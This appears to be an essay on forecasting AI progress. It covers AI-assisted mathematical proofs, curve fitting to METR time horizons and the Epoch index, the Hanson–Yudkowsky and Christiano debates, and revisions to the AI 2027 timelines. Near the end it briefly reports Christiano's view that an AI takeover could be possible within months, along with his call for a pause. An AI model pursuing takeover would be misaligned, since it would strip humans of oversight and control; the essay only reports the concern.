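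A second claim from the same day has weaker support. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. They claim the equations allow a fluid that starts out calm to reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Soon afterwards, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reported that the proof depended on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released.

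OpenAI had claimed a weaker result on the same equations in September, but the computer-checked code did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The researcher who led the study of the mismatch thought the code probably did contain a valid solution. A proof checker certifies only what is in the code, so someone still has to compare the code with what the paper claims.

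For mathematics, the Riemann proof was plainly a jump, like the telegraph cable. The best proven value of θ had stayed at 1 for as long as people had worked on the problem, then fell to ½ within two months. The proof also came much earlier than expected. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

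However, a result can surprise forecasters without breaking a trend. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and AI's record on famous problems was too short to extrapolate. Six months before the Riemann proof, OpenAI announced a solution to a moderately famous problem about distances between points. The Navier–Stokes claim followed in September. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of results at once, including a proof that θ is below 1, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

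These were intermediate steps, but they came extraordinarily quickly and didn't prepare everyone for the next one. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called the October result a "colossal shock" and the November one several orders of magnitude more shocking, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Part of the shock comes from the fact that a proof is all or nothing, so an AI that could complete only 90% of the argument would have had nothing to announce.

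It's also unclear how much of the advance is due to AI alone. Almost all the October results came from giving a model a simple prompt, but the Riemann proof came from repeated attempts in which Alpöge used his expertise to steer Claude, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes, although he says Claude left him behind near the end. Treating both as the work of an unaided model would exaggerate the improvement between October and November. Success in mathematics also doesn't guarantee similar gains elsewhere. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

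A human proof may already have been on the way. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He wrote the draft of about 900 pages without AI, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it's correct, AI brought the proof forward by months rather than the 24 years that Tao's date would imply.

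## What past trends can and cannot tell us

Three scores on ARC-AGI-3 were too few to show which curve AI was following, but a long record can also mislead. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population figures, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) noted a month before that date that the population was still finite. Growth had begun to slow by about 1970 as families got smaller, and nobody could have predicted that from the earlier figures alone.

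### Why early data fit several curves

Many things grow along an S-shaped curve, known as a logistic, that starts out almost exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. Its rule is:

**Growth rate = g × (1 − y/K)**

Here y is the current level, K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate without a ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, logistic growth is therefore only 1% slower than exponential growth. The table shows a measure that starts at 1, has a ceiling of 100 and would double every four months without that ceiling.

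| Months | 0 | 14 | 27 | 39 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| Exponential | 1 | 11 | 99 | 891 | 9,801 |
| Logistic growth rate, as a share of the exponential rate | 99% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

After 14 months, the measure has grown tenfold, but the two curves differ by only about 10%. After 39 months, the exponential forecast is ten times too high.

Measurements of AI are far too imprecise to reveal a 10% difference. For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

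Acceleration can be just as hard to see in early data. Suppose AI helps with its own development, so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from four months. The first three doublings would take 10.8 months instead of 12, a difference too small to notice in noisy data. But all the doublings, however many there are, would fit within 40 months of the start. A year of results could therefore fit a curve that is about to flatten, one that will keep doubling at the same pace, or one that will reach infinity in less than two and a half more years.

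### How soon an acceleration would show

Li and colleagues calculated how much evidence an observer would need to tell steady growth from accelerating growth. In their model, AI research advances through separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea improves AI by the same percentage, and the better AI finds the next idea a little sooner on average. The observer watches the ideas arrive and must decide whether the pace is steady or rising, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Li and colleagues set the strength of the feedback using the central estimates from Chan and colleagues' working paper, with AI initially doubling about every 4.5 months.

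| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the time is still left if progress consists of many small improvements. But if progress comes in doublings, the observer can't be reasonably sure of it until research is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start.

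The strength of the evidence grows roughly in proportion to *n*³ × ℓ², where *n* is the number of ideas seen and ℓ (ell) measures how much each idea speeds up the next. It grows with the cube of *n* because later gaps between ideas differ more from the steady pace than early ones, so the first few ideas provide almost no evidence and each new gap adds more than the one before.

These figures are a best case because Li and colleagues assume an observer who knows the original pace, how strong any acceleration would be, and that it would have begun with the first idea. Not knowing the original pace would probably raise the number of ideas needed by about 60%, though they haven't proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough. Real observers also see product releases and test scores rather than ideas, but they have evidence that the model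 leaves out, such as how much of the research AI is doing.

Chance also makes the date uncertain. When ideas come as doublings, the formula reaches infinity after 19 months on average, but the middle 90% of cases run from about 10 to 32 months. Knowing the exact strength of the feedback doesn't narrow this range, and the uncertainty stays the same proportion of the remaining time until the end. In an example from Li and colleagues, a response that takes twelve months to prepare has a 95% probability of being ready in time only if preparation starts while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The 4.5 months assumed at the start of the model is already too short.

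Uncertainty about the feedback matters even more. Li and colleagues used one published range for r, the returns to research effort, and found a 74% chance that r exceeded 1. In those cases the median wait was about 17 months, but in 15% of them it was more than five years. They stress that all these numbers are meant to illustrate the mathematics, not to forecast AI development.

### Three trends from one table

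METR's time horizons are the best-known series that people extrapolate. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives three doubling times from a single table of results: 196 days over the full series since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and the three rates give very different forecasts from that point.

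| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 44 hours | 159 hours |
| 131 days | 83 hours | 571 hours |
| 89 days | 206 hours | 3,530 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the forecasts for two years ahead range from four weeks' work to well over a year and a half's.

The most recent trend reflects how companies build AI now, but it is based on fewer models. It also starts in the lull after GPT-4 and includes the arrival of reasoning models, so it would be steep even if part of the rise was a one-off jump.

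The oldest trend, in which horizons double every 196 days, has already underestimated progress. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. On that trend, the best model six months later should have had a horizon of just under 7 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The GPT-5 figure predates the correction, so the trend probably underestimated progress by even more. More recent estimates of the doubling time cluster around four months, which Pistillo and colleagues also use. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours would grow to 96 hours in a year.

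METR can no longer measure the best models well enough to distinguish between the three trends. It estimates a model's horizon by comparing its success on tasks of different lengths, which works only if the model fails enough of the long tasks. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In May 2026 it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and in June it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider robust. Extending the three trends to three months after Claude Opus 4.6 gives horizons of about 17, 19 and 24 hours, all of which are consistent with "at least 16".

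Longer tasks would help, but METR has to time skilled people on them. A single measurement on a 200-hour task takes someone five weeks of full-time work.

### A run of S-curves

The same series can also support a forecast that AI will soon level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve starts to flatten at its inflection point, which fell on 6 June 2025, several months before the last model was released. The logistic curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

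That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Ge and colleagues fitted the logistic to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fits its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a model's true horizon is 2 seconds and a curve predicts 10 seconds. The error is tiny in minutes but large on a logarithmic scale, because the prediction is five times too high. A fit that minimises errors in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, while a logarithmic fit also gives real weight to the early years. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

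The simple logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted has not held up. A logistic's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point with a time horizon of 214 minutes, so the ceiling should be no higher than about seven hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. This check is rough because the curve was fitted to results from METR's original tasks, while these figures come from the revised set. Still, the change of tasks is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

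Their second model represents an AI model's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the ability to reason. If both double in a year, the horizon roughly quadruples. If the language model has levelled off and reasoning still doubles, the horizon only doubles, and once both have levelled off, it stops growing. In their fit, the language-model curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and the reasoning curve was due to pass its own in June 2026.

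On this view, what looks like a single exponential is a series of breakthroughs, each taking over as the last one fades. Anyone who extends the exponential is therefore predicting that breakthroughs will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues accept that they might, but say this can only be judged from knowledge of the field, not from the curve.

The forecasts from this model and from METR's exponential stay close together until about July 2026 and then diverge. By then the best AI models had already passed the longest task length METR could measure, so METR's data can't show which forecast was right.

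The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is more helpful here, because Epoch AI can keep adding harder tests. Its leading score did not level off in the summer of 2026. With GPT-6 Astra, it kept rising slightly faster than the earlier rate of 14 points a year. A slowdown that began in June could still be too recent to see, especially if the September models used ideas from earlier in the year.

The ECI is steadier than METR's series. Epoch AI found that the leading score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and the score has stayed close to a straight line since then. The doubling time in METR's series since 2024 is less than half the doubling time for the whole period. A single change of pace in 2024 therefore fits both series about as well as continuous acceleration does.

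A new change in the pace of progress would take time to detect. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best score after three months would be only 3.5 points above the old trend, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model can extend that far in either direction. After a year, the gap would be 14 points, which would be hard to miss. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic, partly in unreleased models, could also take months to show up in the public index.

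### When to trust a trend

Several curves fit the data, so people choose between them based on what they believe is producing the growth. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Hanson describes the history of the world economy as a sequence of exponential growth modes. By his estimates, which Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. The first change made growth about 250 times as fast, and the second made it about 140 times as fast. Another change of that size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days.

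Someone who trusts past trends can still expect fast change. Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about who would gain. Hanson expected faster growth to spread through an economy of organisations that trade and copy one another's ideas, while Yudkowsky thought a single project might leave everyone else behind.

Hanson's rule is to rely on patterns and concepts that have already worked in many other cases, and to be suspicious of a theory devised for an event that has never happened. Yudkowsky agrees that past averages are the best guide when the next case has the same causes as the earlier ones. For example, a student estimating when she will finish an essay should go by how long her last few essays took, however good her plan looks this time. But human brains of much the same design produced both farming and industry, so if machines take over the thinking, the main cause of the trend has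 changed. Yudkowsky would then reason from causes, even if that gives only a rough conclusion and no date.

Both methods are weak here. Hanson has only two changes of growth mode to extrapolate from, and nobody can check Yudkowsky's causal argument against earlier examples. The feedback equation makes that argument more precise, but its conclusion depends on whether r exceeds 1, which we can't determine from existing data. Events since 2008 give some support to both views. Many companies build language models, and they all depend on a huge stock of human writing, which is closer to Hanson's picture. Yudkowsky's picture fits better with the discovery that a single general method works for essays, programs and proofs.

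In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had a narrower disagreement about when to trust trends. Christiano trusts a trend most when many people are competing to improve what it measures, because they will already have found most of the easy gains. He would expect more surprises on a measure that few people had worked on. Yudkowsky replied that smooth trends are easy to find in hindsight, but that nobody knows in advance which trend will stay smooth, or what a system at a given point on it will be able to do.

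Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term event they would predict differently, which was difficult because they expected much the same things over the next few years. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of performing at gold-medal level by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

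Yudkowsky had thought AI at least twice as likely to win gold by 2025 as Christiano had, so its success favours him by about two to one. Failure would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, the percentage chances the two had given it. But both men had thought success unlikely, so the result is stronger evidence against both forecasts than for one over the other. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute did no better. The specialists gave gold by 2025 an average chance of 8.6%, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, gave it 2.3%.

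### Forecasts against events

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has publicly revised its forecasts several times, so readers can see how the group responds to new evidence. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI taking over AI research in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028. His co-authors' medians were later, some in the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, so a later date wouldn't by itself show that the forecasters had been wrong.

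| When | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Project's model, automated coder | May 2031 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | mid-2028, down from late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors, superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 |

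An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on such systems alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The later rows concern this harder milestone, so the forecasts have moved since December by more than the difference between the dates.

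The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that milestone. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. He attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, which isn't the reason the group emphasised.

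The group also graded the scenario and found events moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the group's own estimate, AI was giving researchers only 17% of the boost the scenario had predicted by then. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, but according to a later comment on the blog, it has since risen above the prediction.

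By April 2026, when the AI Futures Project published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automated coder earlier by more than a year, and his colleague Eli Lifland had made a similar change.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes two serious problems with forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether to expect horizons to double faster as AI improves, and the answer can change the forecast enormously.

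Choosing the wrong doubling time can shift a forecast more than a tenfold mistake about the required horizon. Suppose an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, models would reach that in late 2027 if horizons doubled every 89 days, in autumn 2028 at 131 days, and in early 2030 at 196 days. If the requirement were ten times as long, those dates would be about 10, 14 and 21 months later.

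Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, since a speed-up of 1 means no help at all, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the remainder is 0.5. Two doublings would raise it to 2, so engineers would work three times as fast as without AI. The speed-up is more closely related to what the forecast is about than a time horizon is, but it is hard to measure, as METR's trial with programmers showed.

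The forecast changed again three months later, after METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on a measure that had recently shown it far behind. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

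This large change rests mainly on one uncertain estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall pace means that AI could be multiplying the pace of progress by anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4. The authors say that they published quickly because of the urgency and that their model may contain mistakes, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

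Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people were catching up with evidence that the companies had published months earlier. If he's right, the sudden shift in November reflects the forecasters' delay more than a change in AI.

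Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, too, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Christiano thinks an AI takeover could be possible within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. This is compatible with his belief in continuous progress, because a smooth curve can become steep enough to leave very little time.

Other forecasters expect much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, before METR's investigation. The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, both assuming that it arrives before 2100. The survey used a demanding standard: the AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could take over AI research well before it met that standard, so the forecasts of 2027 and 2050 conflict less than they seem to.

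Nobody can check those dates yet, but the panel also answered questions about the near future, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting that AI would speed up research much sooner than it did. Forecasters have tended to expect test results to improve more slowly than they did and the practical effects to arrive sooner. METR's report from Anthropic is the first strong sign that those effects may be catching up with the forecasts.
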